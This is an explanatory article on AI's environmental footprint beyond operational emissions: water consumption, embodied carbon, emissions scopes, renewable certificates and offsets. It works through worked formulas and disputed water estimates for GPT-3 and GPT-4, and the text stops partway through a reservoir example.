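# The environmental footprint of AI research beyond operational emissions: water, embodied carbon and offsets

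## What is counted beyond a model's electricity

Training an AI model means running hundreds or thousands of specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), for days or months. Generating the electricity they use emits greenhouse gases wherever coal or gas plants supply part of it. Developers who publish a climate figure for a model usually give these operational emissions for the final training run, the one that produced the released version. They report the figure in tonnes of CO2 equivalent (tCO2e), a unit that measures all greenhouse gases by their warming effect relative to CO2.

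The electricity used in a model's final training run is only part of its footprint. Before that run, the team also uses electricity to test ideas on smaller models, search for good hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training starts) and restart failed runs. Making the chips, servers and buildings caused further emissions, known as embodied carbon. Data centres often evaporate water to get rid of heat, as do many of the power plants that supply them. Serving users after release adds to the footprint in proportion to the model's popularity. Some published totals already subtract renewable energy purchases or carbon credits, so a low total may reflect those purchases rather than efficient computing.

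*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) frames its account of OLMo, a family of openly documented language models, with an expression that Schwartz and colleagues introduced in 2020. The computation needed for a research result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one training example, D is the number of examples and H is the number of experiments. Published figures normally cover E × D but leave out H, which is needed to measure research compute, meaning all the computing used to develop a model rather than serve it.

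### Three formulas and one invented run

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 1,000 GPUs for 1,000 hours, and each GPU, with its share of the rest of the server, draws one kilowatt. The run uses a million GPU-hours and a million kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). All the numbers for this run are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The carbon from its electricity is

*carbon = energy × PUE × grid carbon intensity*

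Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, fans and wiring losses add 20% to the electricity the computers use. Grid carbon intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local supply. If a run's computers use 1,000,000 kWh and the grid emits 0.4 kg CO2e per kWh, the run emits 1,000,000 × 1.2 × 0.4 = 480,000 kg, or 480 tCO2e.

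The formula is simple, but its energy term depends on choices about how to estimate power use. Some developers assume that every GPU runs at its maximum rated power throughout. Morrison and colleagues logged the actual power draw several times a second, but only for the GPUs, so they call their totals a lower bound.

For water, the usual short form is

*water = energy × PUE × (on-site WUE + off-site WUE)*

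Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water consumed per kilowatt-hour, both on-site to cool the data centre and off-site at the power plants. At 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour on-site and 2 litres off-site, the run consumes 1,000,000 × 1.2 × 2.5 = 3 million litres.

Morrison and colleagues use this form, which is slightly wrong because it applies PUE to the on-site term. On-site WUE is measured per unit of the computers' electricity, while power plants must supply the whole building, so PUE belongs only on the off-site term. *Making AI Less ‘Thirsty’* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 studies, both write it that way. The corrected total for the invented run is 500,000 + 2,400,000 = 2.9 million litres. The difference is only about 3 per cent here, but it grows at sites that evaporate a lot of water. With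 an on-site WUE of 2 litres, the total is 4.8 million litres uncorrected and 4.4 million corrected. The correction makes no difference for OLMo, because Morrison and colleagues set the on-site term to zero, reasoning that the closed-loop cooling system evaporates no water.

The label "closed loop" needs checking at each site, because these systems can still use water. Masanet points out that some closed-loop cooling towers spray water over the outside of the pipes, and that halls full of liquid-cooled servers often need humidified air. Filling the loops initially also takes water, which WUE leaves out, but the amount is small. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a large data centre, with 100 megawatts of computers, takes roughly half a million to 1.5 million litres, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

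The third formula charges a job with part of the carbon from making the hardware:

*embodied carbon charged to a job = carbon of manufacture ÷ lifetime hours × hours used*

Amortisation spreads the carbon emitted in making hardware over the hardware's working life. The manufacturing figure ideally comes from a life cycle assessment (LCA), a standard method that adds up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal. If making one GPU and its share of the server emits 700 kg of CO2e, and the machine works for 35,000 hours, each GPU-hour accounts for 0.02 kg, and a run of one million GPU-hours accounts for 20 tonnes.

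The assumed lifetime affects the result as much as the manufacturing figure does. Morrison and colleagues in effect assume 35,000 working hours, or four years of running around the clock. If a machine is idle half the time, its 700 kg of manufacturing emissions is spread over only 17,500 working hours, and the run's share doubles to 40 tonnes.

Embodied carbon's share of a run's emissions depends on the grid. The 20 tonnes from making the hardware are small beside 480 tonnes from electricity. In a region that relies mostly on hydropower or nuclear power, with an intensity of 0.02 kg per kWh, electricity for the same run accounts for 24 tonnes. The hardware still accounts for 20, because it was made elsewhere on another grid. Embodied carbon therefore makes up the largest share of emissions in the cases that developers present as clean.

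The same division works for water used in chip factories, although Li and colleagues left that water out of their estimate because manufacturers publish so little about it. The same formulas cover experiments once their GPU-hours are added. If the laboratory spent another 500,000 GPU-hours on trials before the final run, every total above would rise by half, about the proportion that Morrison and colleagues found for OLMo.

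### Whose emissions they are

Companies classify their emissions by the rules of the GHG Protocol, a partnership that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development convened in 1998. Its *Scope 3 Standard* describes three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources a company owns or controls, such as a data centre's backup diesel generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products, in fifteen categories that include purchased goods, capital goods, business travel and the disposal of products it sold.

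If the laboratory owns its data centre, the hypothetical run's 480 tonnes from electricity are Scope 2 and the 20 tonnes from hardware are Scope 3. If it rents the machines from a cloud company, the electricity emissions count as the cloud company's Scope 2 and the laboratory's Scope 3. The physical emissions are the same in both cases, but the GHG Protocol requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 and gives them discretion over Scope 3, so a laboratory that rents all its machines could follow the rules and report almost no emissions.

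Researchers have applied the emissions scopes to water. Li and colleagues put on-site cooling water in Scope 1, water used by power plants in Scope 2 and water used to make chips and servers in Scope 3. A data centre's cooling therefore counts under Scope 1 for the water it evaporates and under Scope 2 for the water used to generate the electricity it uses.

### Two totals for the same electricity

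Most large companies report Scope 2 emissions twice. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* (2015) requires both a location-based and a market-based figure from companies operating where buyers can choose their electricity supply by contract. The location-based method multiplies electricity use by the average emissions rate of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions rates attached to what the company has bought, such as supply contracts with particular generators, a utility's green tariff, or certificates. For electricity not covered by such purchases, it uses the rate of the residual mix, which is the average for power that nobody has claimed.

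The invented run used 1,200 MWh at the meter, which gives a location-based total of 480 tonnes. If the laboratory buys certificates for 900 MWh of wind power, the market-based method counts those 900 MWh as zero. The other 300 MWh are counted at the residual mix, which is dirtier than the grid average because other buyers have already claimed much of the clean power. At 0.5 kg per kWh, they come to 150 tonnes. Buying certificates for the other 300 MWh as well would bring the market-based total to zero, even though the same power stations burned the same fuel in each case.

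Both methods divide past emissions among the users of a grid, and neither measures whether the purchase led anyone to build a wind farm. The 2015 rules ask that certificates come from the same market as the consumption and from as close to the same time as possible, but they still allow solar power generated at noon to cover a training run at midnight. In its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* notice, the GHG Protocol proposed to keep both totals and tighten the market-based one by requiring hour-by-hour matching and power that can be delivered to the buyer. Respondents disagreed about what Scope 2 reporting is for. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would revise the draft and study whether to allow several reporting approaches. It plans another consultation for the second quarter of 2027, and the 2015 rules remain in force until the final standard, which it plans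 to publish jointly with the International Organization for Standardization at the end of 2028.

### Certificates, offsets and removal credits

Companies buy three instruments to lower their reported footprints. A renewable energy certificate records that a generator produced one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and it is unbundled when the generator sells it separately from the power itself. The certificate lowers a company's market-based Scope 2 emissions by changing the emission rate it may apply to its own electricity. Carbon offsets are measured in tonnes and can be set against emissions of any scope. An avoidance offset represents a tonne that someone elsewhere did not emit, for instance because a forest stayed standing, and its size depends on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A carbon removal credit represents a tonne of CO2 taken out of the air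 and stored, in soil or underground. If a laboratory emits a tonne and buys an avoidance offset, its tonne is still in the air, and the claim is that there would otherwise have been two. A durable removal takes the tonne back out. INET Oxford's *The Oxford Offsetting Principles*, revised in 2024, therefore recommends that buyers move to removals with durable storage for whatever they still emit at the net-zero date.

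Credits of either kind depend on additionality, meaning that the reduction or removal would not have happened without the money from the credit. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Market Instruments* lists an additionality test as a requirement for offsets but not for renewable energy certificates. A company can therefore lower its market-based total with certificates from a wind farm that would have run anyway. Offsets face the stricter test, though they may not pass it in practice, and companies still cannot subtract them from Scopes 1, 2 or 3. The GHG Protocol's *Land Sector and Removals Standard and Guidance* (2026) requires companies to report credits separately, so a "net" figure is a claim that a company makes in addition to its emissions inventory.

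### Why a litre depends on where and when

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there, so a tonne does about the same harm wherever and whenever it is emitted. This is why emissions can be traded by the tonne. Water does not mix globally in this way, and the first difficulty in measuring its use is deciding which water to count.

Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a source. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. A power plant that passes river water through its condensers once withdraws an enormous volume and returns nearly all of it. According to Masanet, published withdrawal factors for power plants run from zero to more than 200 litres per kWh, while consumption factors stay below 5. At the American average withdrawal of 43.8 litres per kWh that Li and colleagues cite, the power plants supplying the invented run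 would withdraw about 53 million litres, compared with the 2.4 million they consume. Either figure could correctly appear in a headline about how much water the run "uses". Privette, in *AI and Water*, notes that withdrawals determine the permits and the size of the pipes, whereas consumption determines how much water a river basin has left in a drought.

Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balancing Bits and Drops* that a litre from a dry county in a dry month can do orders of magnitude more damage than a litre from a wet one, so they weight each litre by local scarcity. The weights come from AWARE-US, a model that estimates how much water remains in each US county each month after people and ecosystems have taken what they need. Each weight is the national reference value divided by the county's value, with limits at 0.1 and 100. If the invented run evaporates its 500,000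 on-site litres in a county with a weight of 0.5, they count as 250,000 litres, but in a county with a weight of 20 they count as 10 million. The off-site litres need separate weights, since the power plants may be in very different counties. Renewable energy certificates do not offset this water use, because a wind farm elsewhere does not return water to the river beside the gas plant that supplied the power.

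Season matters for public water systems as well as rivers, because cooling towers evaporate more water in hot weather. Li and colleagues give 1 litre per kWh as Google's average over a year and all its sites, and 9 litres per kWh for a large commercial data centre during an Arizona summer. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that data centres need the most water on the hottest days of the year, when many American communities have no spare capacity to supply it. Annual water totals and annual WUE figures do not show this peak.

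Operators can avoid evaporating water on site by using dry cooling, which blows outside air over the coolant pipes but generally takes more electricity. If it raises the invented run's PUE from 1.2 to 1.4, on-site water falls from 500,000 litres to zero, off-site water rises from 2.4 to 2.8 million litres, and carbon rises from 480 to 560 tonnes. This saves only 100,000 litres of water in total and adds 80 tonnes of carbon. The switch may still be worthwhile if water is scarce in the town but not at the power plants, so total litres alone can't settle the choice. Newer AI servers may avoid much of this trade-off because they can run on coolant as warm as 45 °C, which, by Masanet's rule of thumb, outside air at up to 40 °C can cool without a chiller.

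## GPT-3 and the water used to train a model

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which it had trained in Microsoft's data centres. OpenAI published nothing about the water this took, but Microsoft publishes PUE and WUE figures for many of its sites. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, and three colleagues used these figures to estimate the water consumption. They posted a first version of their paper, *Making AI Less 'Thirsty'*, in April 2023 and later published a revised one in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. In the published version, they estimate that training GPT-3 in Microsoft's American data centres could consume 5.4 million litres of water. About 700,000 litres of that evaporate at the data centre, and power plants consume the rest.

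### The calculation

The starting point is an energy figure of 1,287 MWh, which David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021. Li, Ren and colleagues apply three averages to it. Microsoft's American data centres had a PUE of 1.17 and an on-site WUE of 0.55 litres per kWh. American power plants consume 3.142 litres for each kWh, according to the World Resources Institute. The rest is multiplication:

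*on-site water = 1,287,000 kWh × 0.55 = 708,000 litres*

*off-site water = 1,287,000 kWh × 1.17 × 3.142 = 4,731,000 litres*

The 2023 preprint of *Making AI Less ‘Thirsty’* gives the same on-site figure but a total of only 3.5 million litres. Nearly all of the difference is in the estimate of water used at power plants. Ren's group first used an average of 1.8 litres per kWh, which leaves out evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, and then switched to a source that includes it. The total rose by more than half without any new information about GPT-3.

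The preprint compares the on-site water with what BMW uses to make 370 cars. Andy Masley, an independent researcher and persistent critic of claims about AI's water use, writes in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that the average American's way of life consumes 422 gallons (1,600 litres) of fresh water a day. At that rate, the full 5.4 million litres is what about nine Americans consume in a year.

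### What the estimate had to assume

OpenAI never said where it trained GPT-3, so the calculation uses the American average. The efficiency figures come from a later year than the training, because Ren's group used the most recent ones Microsoft had published. The energy figure is also an estimate. The calculation covers one successful run and, according to a footnote in the preprint, excludes hyperparameter searches and failed attempts. If OpenAI's experiments added 50%, as experiments did for OLMo, the total would be about 8 million litres.

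The unknown location matters most. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation for 17 places where Microsoft runs or was building data centres, and these are some of the results:

| Location | PUE | On-site WUE (litres per kWh) | On-site water (million litres) | Total water (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US average | 1.17 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 5.44 |
| Texas | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 2.44 |
| Virginia | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 3.68 |
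| Arizona | 1.18 | 1.63 | 2.10 | 9.63 |
| Washington State | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 15.29 |
| Ireland | 1.19 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.29 |
| India (projected) | 1.43 | 0 | 0 | 6.34 |
| Indonesia (projected) | 1.32 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 6.30 |

Training GPT-3 would evaporate nearly twelve times as much water on-site in Arizona as in Virginia. Total water use, which includes the water used to generate electricity, varies almost sevenfold between locations and ranks them differently, because it depends mostly on the local power plants. Washington State has the highest total because it gets most of its electricity from dams, and the total includes water that evaporates from the lakes behind them.

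### How a cooling tower uses up water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which a data centre has to move outdoors. Air or liquid first carries the heat away from the chips without consuming water. Many data centres then use a cooling tower to release the heat outside. Before the heat reaches the tower, a refrigeration machine called a chiller usually transfers it to a separate stream of water. The tower spreads this water out while air moves through it. Some of the water evaporates, taking heat with it, and the rest returns to the chiller cooler.

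Evaporation in a cooling tower leaves salts and minerals behind. After three to ten passes, the operator has to drain the remaining water and replace it, often with drinking water, because dirty water clogs pipes and feeds bacteria. With good-quality water, about 80 per cent of what a tower takes in evaporates and the rest is drained.

Evaporating a litre of water absorbs roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a cooling tower that shed all its heat this way would lose about 1.5 litres per kWh. Microsoft's American average of 0.55 is a little over a third of that, which fits a group of sites where outside air does much of the cooling for much of the year. The preprint's worst case of 4.9 million litres on-site is probably too high. Ren's group assumed a data centre that consumes 3.8 litres per kWh, a figure from a 2015 newspaper article. Server heat alone cannot evaporate that much,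 so the site would also have to drain a great deal of water or produce more heat in its cooling plant than in its servers.

Weather affects how much water a cooling tower uses. Cool air takes up some heat from the water directly, and evaporation removes the rest. As the air gets warmer and more humid, less heat leaves by direct contact, so more water has to evaporate. Engineers track the combination of warmth and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth.

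Ren's group tested how season affects the water used to train LaMDA, a Google dialogue model whose training used 451 MWh over 57.7 days. Google had not said where or when it trained the model, so they simulated the run at four Google sites, in Virginia, Nevada, Texas and Oregon, with different starting months and the hourly weather of 2022. The highest water total was more than three times the lowest, and summer was generally the worst time to train. Their cooling tower formula gives over 3 litres per kWh even at a wet-bulb temperature of 10 °C, which is again more than server heat can evaporate, so the seasonal pattern is more reliable than the litre figures.

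A developer can take advantage of the pattern by delaying a short job until midnight, but a two-month run spans every hour of the day, so the developer can choose only the month and the site. The site with the lowest carbon emissions may also have a large water footprint. In Nevada, the simulated run had low emissions because of solar power but a large water footprint because of the heat.

### Closed loops and dry coolers

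A closed loop seals only the circuit that carries heat away from the servers, so the site may still evaporate water to get the heat out of the building. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes an advanced data centre under construction whose operator advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water, but has also secured the right to draw 8 million gallons (30 million litres) a day from the public supply for evaporative cooling on the hottest days.

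Some data centres use outside air instead of cooling towers, evaporating water only when the air is hotter than about 29 °C. Others use dry coolers, which work like a car radiator and evaporate no water. Dry coolers need more electricity because they can't cool the liquid below the air temperature, whereas evaporation can, so on hot days the operator has to run the fans harder or switch on chillers.

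Large technology companies report that their water-cooled sites use 25 to 35 per cent less electricity than air-cooled ones, with the biggest savings in summer, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. The gap is smaller over a whole year. One company operates two data centres in Nevada, and the mostly dry-cooled one had a PUE 6 to 10 per cent higher than the other.

By a rough estimate from these numbers, dry cooling would have reduced GPT-3's total water consumption at an average Microsoft site in the United States, but probably increased it in Virginia. At the average site, it saves 0.55 litres on-site for each kWh the servers use. Power plants consume 3.142 litres per kWh, so the total falls as long as the PUE rises by less than about 0.175. A 10 per cent rise from 1.17 is only 0.12, though it would add about a tenth to the carbon from electricity. In Virginia, where the site evaporates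 little to begin with, the saving disappears at a rise of 0.06. Microsoft's projection for India is an extreme case, with no evaporation at all and a PUE of 1.43. With the American PUE instead, the run there would consume about 1.15 million litres less at power plants, which is more than the average American site would evaporate for the same run.

Operators have little financial reason to make the switch. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI data centers are less thirsty now, tech giants say* (2026), Ren says that water is generally much cheaper than electricity and that the incentives to save water have more to do with public relations.

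### A bottle of water for 10 to 50 answers

Li and colleagues' best-known estimate for GPT-3 is much smaller than their training figure. They estimated that the model consumes a 500 ml bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. OpenAI had written that generating 100 pages with GPT-3 takes about 0.4 kWh, or 0.004 kWh a page. Li and colleagues used the per-page figure as the energy for one request, with about 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. At US average rates, a request consumes 2.2 ml on-site and 14.7 ml at power plants, or 16.9 ml in all, so a bottle covers about 30 requests. That number ranges from 10 in Washington State to 70 in Ireland. By Privette's breakdown, only about 65 ml of the bottle evaporates at the data centre.

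Ren's group had first given the range as 20 to 50 questions and answers, using an energy estimate from a blog post and a guess that on-site WUE lay between 0.5 and 5 litres per kWh. Ren repeated that version accurately in *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023), a Markup interview from the month the preprint appeared. Later writers dropped the conditions. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) attributes the bottle to 10 to 50 "AI responses" in general. It also gives AI's water footprint in 2027 as 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, which is the original figure for withdrawal, while the original figure for consumption is about a tenth as large. ISACA's *AI's Environmental Impact Is Harder to Measure Than It Looks* cites another common version, 500 ml for each conversation.

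The claim that a single answer uses a whole bottle of water has a separate origin. In September 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with Ren, estimated that writing one 100-word email with GPT-4, a larger model, consumed 519 ml. Fortune's *How much water does AI use?* and many other outlets repeated the figure, and in popular retellings it became a bottle for every prompt to any chatbot. Readers who knew the earlier estimate could easily mistake the two for the same finding, though they differ by a factor of about 30.

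In *I might have found the specific way*, Masley traces that factor to the 140 watt-hours assumed for one email, 35 times the GPT-3 figure. He points out that a 10-kilowatt server would have to spend 50 seconds on that email alone to use that much energy, whereas such servers answer many requests at once. Since Ren had not published a method, Masley tries to reconstruct it. In his reconstruction, Ren took the energy use of a smaller model, Llama-3-70B, and scaled it up in proportion to GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters. GPT-4 reportedly uses only about 280 billion of them at a time, so this would inflate the result about sixfold. Masley combines this with other errors, the largest being test measurements that may overstate commercial energy use by 4 to 20 times, and concludes that the one-bottle estimate is 50 to 250 times too high.

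Part of this reconstruction looks doubtful. Ren told Sentient, for its article *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that the energy figure was a mid-2024 estimate from EcoLogits, an organisation that estimates the energy use of AI services. He wrote that the estimate was "time-specific, assumption-based" and that people should not apply it to ChatGPT in general or to today's optimised systems. EcoLogits now estimates about 6 ml of water for an email written with ChatGPT.

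Masley told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that current models probably use roughly thirty times less water per prompt than the bottle. That is about 17 ml, almost exactly the American average that Ren's group had calculated for GPT-3. The group had called its estimate conservative because tests on models of similar or smaller size found 0.010 to 0.016 kWh per request. Masley's reason for distrusting such tests applies here too. Both sides agree on how to convert energy use into water use, but they disagree about the energy used per answer, which only the companies can measure.

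### Altman's figures

In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the claim that a ChatGPT query takes 17 gallons of water as "completely untrue", according to Business Today's *It takes a lot of energy to train a human too* (2026). He was right about that. Seventeen gallons is 64 litres, some 3,800 times what Li and colleagues estimated for GPT-3 and over 100 times the *Washington Post*'s figure for GPT-4. But he also called the water issue "totally fake". He said it used to be true when data centres used evaporative cooling, "but now that we don't do that".

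His own earlier numbers are hard to reconcile with this. In June 2025 he wrote that an average query takes 0.34 watt-hours and 0.000085 gallons, or 0.32 ml, of water. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman's Lies About ChatGPT Are Growing Bolder* criticises him for giving no source. Dividing the water by the energy gives about 0.95 litres per kWh, well above the 0.55 that Ren's group used for GPT-3. If the water figure covers cooling, it implies a good deal of evaporation. It can hardly include the water consumed by power plants, which at the American average would add another 1 ml per query.

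Altman later claimed that 38,000 queries use as much water as one almond. Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* calculates that this is about 0.11 ml per query, a third of his 2025 figure. Experts told Abridged (*Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?*, 2026) that companies publish too little for anyone to verify the claim.

### Cooling in newer data centres

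Some companies are giving up evaporative cooling at new sites. According to Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024), all the data centres the company has designed since August 2024 use a sealed loop, filled once during construction, that carries heat from the chips to chillers. Microsoft estimates that this saves more than 125 million litres of water a year per data centre. It says that replacing evaporation with mechanical cooling raises PUE, but expects annual energy use to rise only slightly because the new chips tolerate warmer liquid. It planned pilots in Arizona and Wisconsin for 2026 and expected the first sites with the new design to open in late 2027. In September 2026 it announced a cloud region in Hyderabad that will use effectively no water for cooling, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s ‘Zero-Water’ Promise* (2026).

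Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in AI data centres, claimed in June 2026 that the water problem is "largely solved" (Okemwa, 2026, *NVIDIA's next‑gen AI infrastructure promises water relief for communities*). According to Hürriyet Daily News, Nvidia's newest design runs on 45 °C coolant, compared with about 32 °C in most closed loops in 2024, but still needs chilled air or evaporation in extreme climates and during heat waves.

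Most data centres do not yet use these designs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that its new AI data centres use as little water in a year as a restaurant. *Microsoft CEO says new AI data centers use as little water annually* (Uko, 2026) notes that critics responded by pointing to the company's more than 500 existing ones. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) describes evaporative cooling, which consumes water, as especially common in newer, larger facilities, so Altman's statement does not describe the industry as a whole.

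The GPT-3 estimate assumes 0.55 litres per kWh, which is out of date for Microsoft. The company's data-centre efficiency page reports 0.34 for the Americas in the year to June 2025, and at that rate the GPT-3 run would evaporate about 440,000 litres on-site. At the newest sites, on-site evaporation should be close to zero. For the industry as a whole, 0.55 is neither clearly too high nor too low, since five of the largest operators ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 in 2024, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. At those rates, the GPT-3 run would evaporate between 130,000 and 1.75 million litres on-site. But on-site water was only 13 per cent of the American total, so even a data centre that evaporated nothing would leave the 4.7 million litres at the power plants.

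## The power plants behind American data centres

Power plants account for most of the water in the GPT-3 estimate. How much water a plant consumes depends on its fuel and cooling system. For dams, it also depends on an accounting choice, which partly explains why estimates for the same amount of electricity can differ almost eightfold.

Coal and nuclear plants boil water and drive a turbine with the steam. They must condense the steam before pumps can return it to the boiler, and the heat this releases goes into a separate stream of cooling water. Many older plants on large rivers take this cooling water from the river and return it a few degrees warmer, which makes a little more of the river evaporate. Others recirculate it through cooling towers, which withdraw far less water but evaporate more.

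The amount of water a cooling tower evaporates can be roughly estimated from the plant's efficiency. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it sheds about two kilowatt-hours of heat for every one it generates. Evaporating a litre of water removes two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a tower that relied on evaporation alone would lose about 3 litres per kWh of electricity. Real towers lose about 2.5, because the passing air carries off some of the heat directly. Combined-cycle gas plants need much less water. They burn gas in one turbine and use its exhaust to raise steam for a second, and only the second needs a condenser.

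Macknick, Newmark and colleagues (2012) collected published figures for American plants in *Operational water consumption and withdrawal factors for electricity generating technologies*. Their medians, converted to litres and rounded, cover running the plant but not mining or growing its fuel:

| Power source | Water consumed (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|
| Coal, cooling tower | 2.6 |
| Coal, river water used once | 0.9 |
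| Nuclear, cooling tower | 2.5 |
| Nuclear, river water used once | 1.0 |
| Combined-cycle gas, cooling tower | about 0.75 |
| Hydropower | 17 (range 5 to 68) |
| Solar panels | 0.1 or less |
| Wind | almost none |

Wind turbines, solar panels and dams have no steam to condense. Solar farms use a little water, mostly to wash the panels. The figure for dams comes from evaporation off the lakes behind them, and the range is wide because some dams hold back a deep, narrow lake while others flood a plain, which exposes a larger surface to sun and wind.

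### The Berkeley estimate

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced the most widely used American total for a study requested by Congress. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the country's data centres used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of American electricity. Generating that electricity consumed nearly 800 billion litres (211 billion gallons) of water, about twelve times the 66 billion litres consumed in cooling the data centres themselves.

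To get the larger number, the Berkeley group assigned every county to its balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply and demand on that part of the grid. They then combined hourly records of power traded between these authorities with data on each plant's generation and water consumption. They found that generating the electricity data centres use consumes an average of 4.52 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.35 for all American electricity, so data centres are on slightly more water-intensive grids than other customers. Both averages include evaporation from reservoirs.

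*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that the estimate leaves out power that data centres generate themselves and power purchase agreements, the long-term contracts that companies sign with particular generators. The Berkeley group acknowledge both gaps and say they had no data on individual sites.

Of the two omissions, on-site generation matters more. A contract with a distant wind farm, like a certificate in market-based carbon accounting, need not change which plants run near the data centre. On-site generators do replace grid power, and a gas turbine with no steam stage consumes almost no water. As more operators install their own turbines, the Berkeley factor will overstate their water use.

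Reservoir evaporation affects the total more than either omission. For GPT-3, Ren's group initially used a factor of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, which excludes reservoirs. Applied to the data centres' 2023 electricity use, that factor gives about 320 billion litres (84 billion gallons), well under half the Berkeley figure but still nearly five times what the data centres evaporated on site. Power generation therefore consumes more water than on-site cooling whether or not reservoirs are counted, but the often-quoted ratio of twelve to one depends heavily on including them.

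Data centres' direct and indirect water use is small nationally, at under 1 per cent of American consumption according to ITIF, but it is growing with electricity demand. The laboratory's newer study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), covers electricity but not water. It estimates 192 TWh for 2024, revises earlier years slightly downwards and projects 649 TWh for 2030. At 4.52 litres per kWh, that would mean about 870 billion litres in 2024 and 2.9 trillion in 2030, although the 2030 figure assumes that the mix of power plants stays as it was in 2023.

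### From 1.29 litres to 10

Estimates of the water consumed by AI training depend heavily on the factor used for litres per kWh of electricity. Morrison and colleagues trained the OLMo models on one cluster in Texas and another in Iowa, and used factors from the World Resources Institute's 2020 guidance of 1.29 litres per kWh for Texas and 3.10 for Iowa. Their experiments for the 13-billion-parameter model in Iowa used about a third less electricity, including cooling overheads, than those for the 7-billion-parameter models in Texas, but consumed an estimated 402,000 litres of water, compared with 252,000.

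The Texas figure is easy to understand, since the state runs mostly on gas and wind and gets almost no electricity from hydropower. Iowa's figure of 3.10 is harder to explain, because wind turbines generate more than half of the state's electricity, which should make the figure low. The most likely explanation is that it covers a wider regional grid, including coal plants in neighbouring states and the large reservoirs on the Missouri River. An analyst's choice of grid boundary can therefore affect the figure as much as the location of the computers.

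The United Nations University's water institute published a much higher figure in June 2026. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, estimate that training a model like GPT-5 has a water footprint of 1 billion litres. OpenAI has published no energy figure for GPT-5, so they assume 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) by extrapolating from GPT-3 and GPT-4. Dividing the water by the energy gives 10 litres per kWh. The same 100 GWh gives very different totals at other published factors:

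| Factor | Litres per kWh | Water for 100 GWh (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, used by Morrison and colleagues | 1.29 | 129 |
| Iowa, used by Morrison and colleagues | 3.10 | 310 |
| US average, used for GPT-3 | 3.14 | 314 |
| US average, Shehabi and colleagues | 4.35 | 435 |
| World average, Aczel and colleagues | 10 | 1,000 |
| Brazil, Aczel and colleagues | 29 | 2,900 |

Most of the gap between the American figures and the UN one comes from geography. Aczel and colleagues multiplied by a world average, but their country figures put the United States in a group of grids whose water footprint is 43 to 66 per cent lower. That is roughly 3.4 to 5.7 litres per kWh, a range that includes the Berkeley average. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 in the United States, the UN report's data give a footprint of 340 to 570 million litres, so the headline figure is about two to three times too high for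 that run.

The world average is high because of dams and, to a lesser extent, bioenergy. Free Press Journal gives the report's figures as 29 litres per kWh for Brazil, which relies heavily on hydropower, and more than 21 for Canada, Switzerland and Sweden. Fossil and nuclear plants generate about two thirds of the world's electricity, but even at 2.6 litres per kWh they would contribute less than 2 of the 10 litres in the world average. Bioenergy supplies only a few per cent, but the authors put its water footprint at more than 30 times that of coal, presumably because they count the water that crops take up. If they assign about 60 litres per kWh to bioenergy, a rough calculation shows that they must assign around 45 to hydropower to bring the average near 10. Those two values also nearly reproduce Brazil's 29. The 45 litres is within the range that Macknick and colleagues found for hydropower,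 but more than twice their median.

The investment research firm MSCI, in *When AI Meets Water Scarcity*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate of roughly 560 billion litres of water a year for the world's data centres. Aczel and colleagues estimate about eight times as much, 4.5 trillion litres in 2025, for generating the electricity alone. The agency's figure works out at under 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, including cooling, so it can include little of the evaporation from hydropower reservoirs.

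### Sharing out a reservoir

Suppose a dam's reservoir covers 100 square kilometres and loses a metre of water a year to evaporation, while the dam's turbines generate 2 TWh a year. The reservoir loses 100 billion litres a year, or 50 litres for every kilowatt-hour. These numbers are invented but realistic in size.

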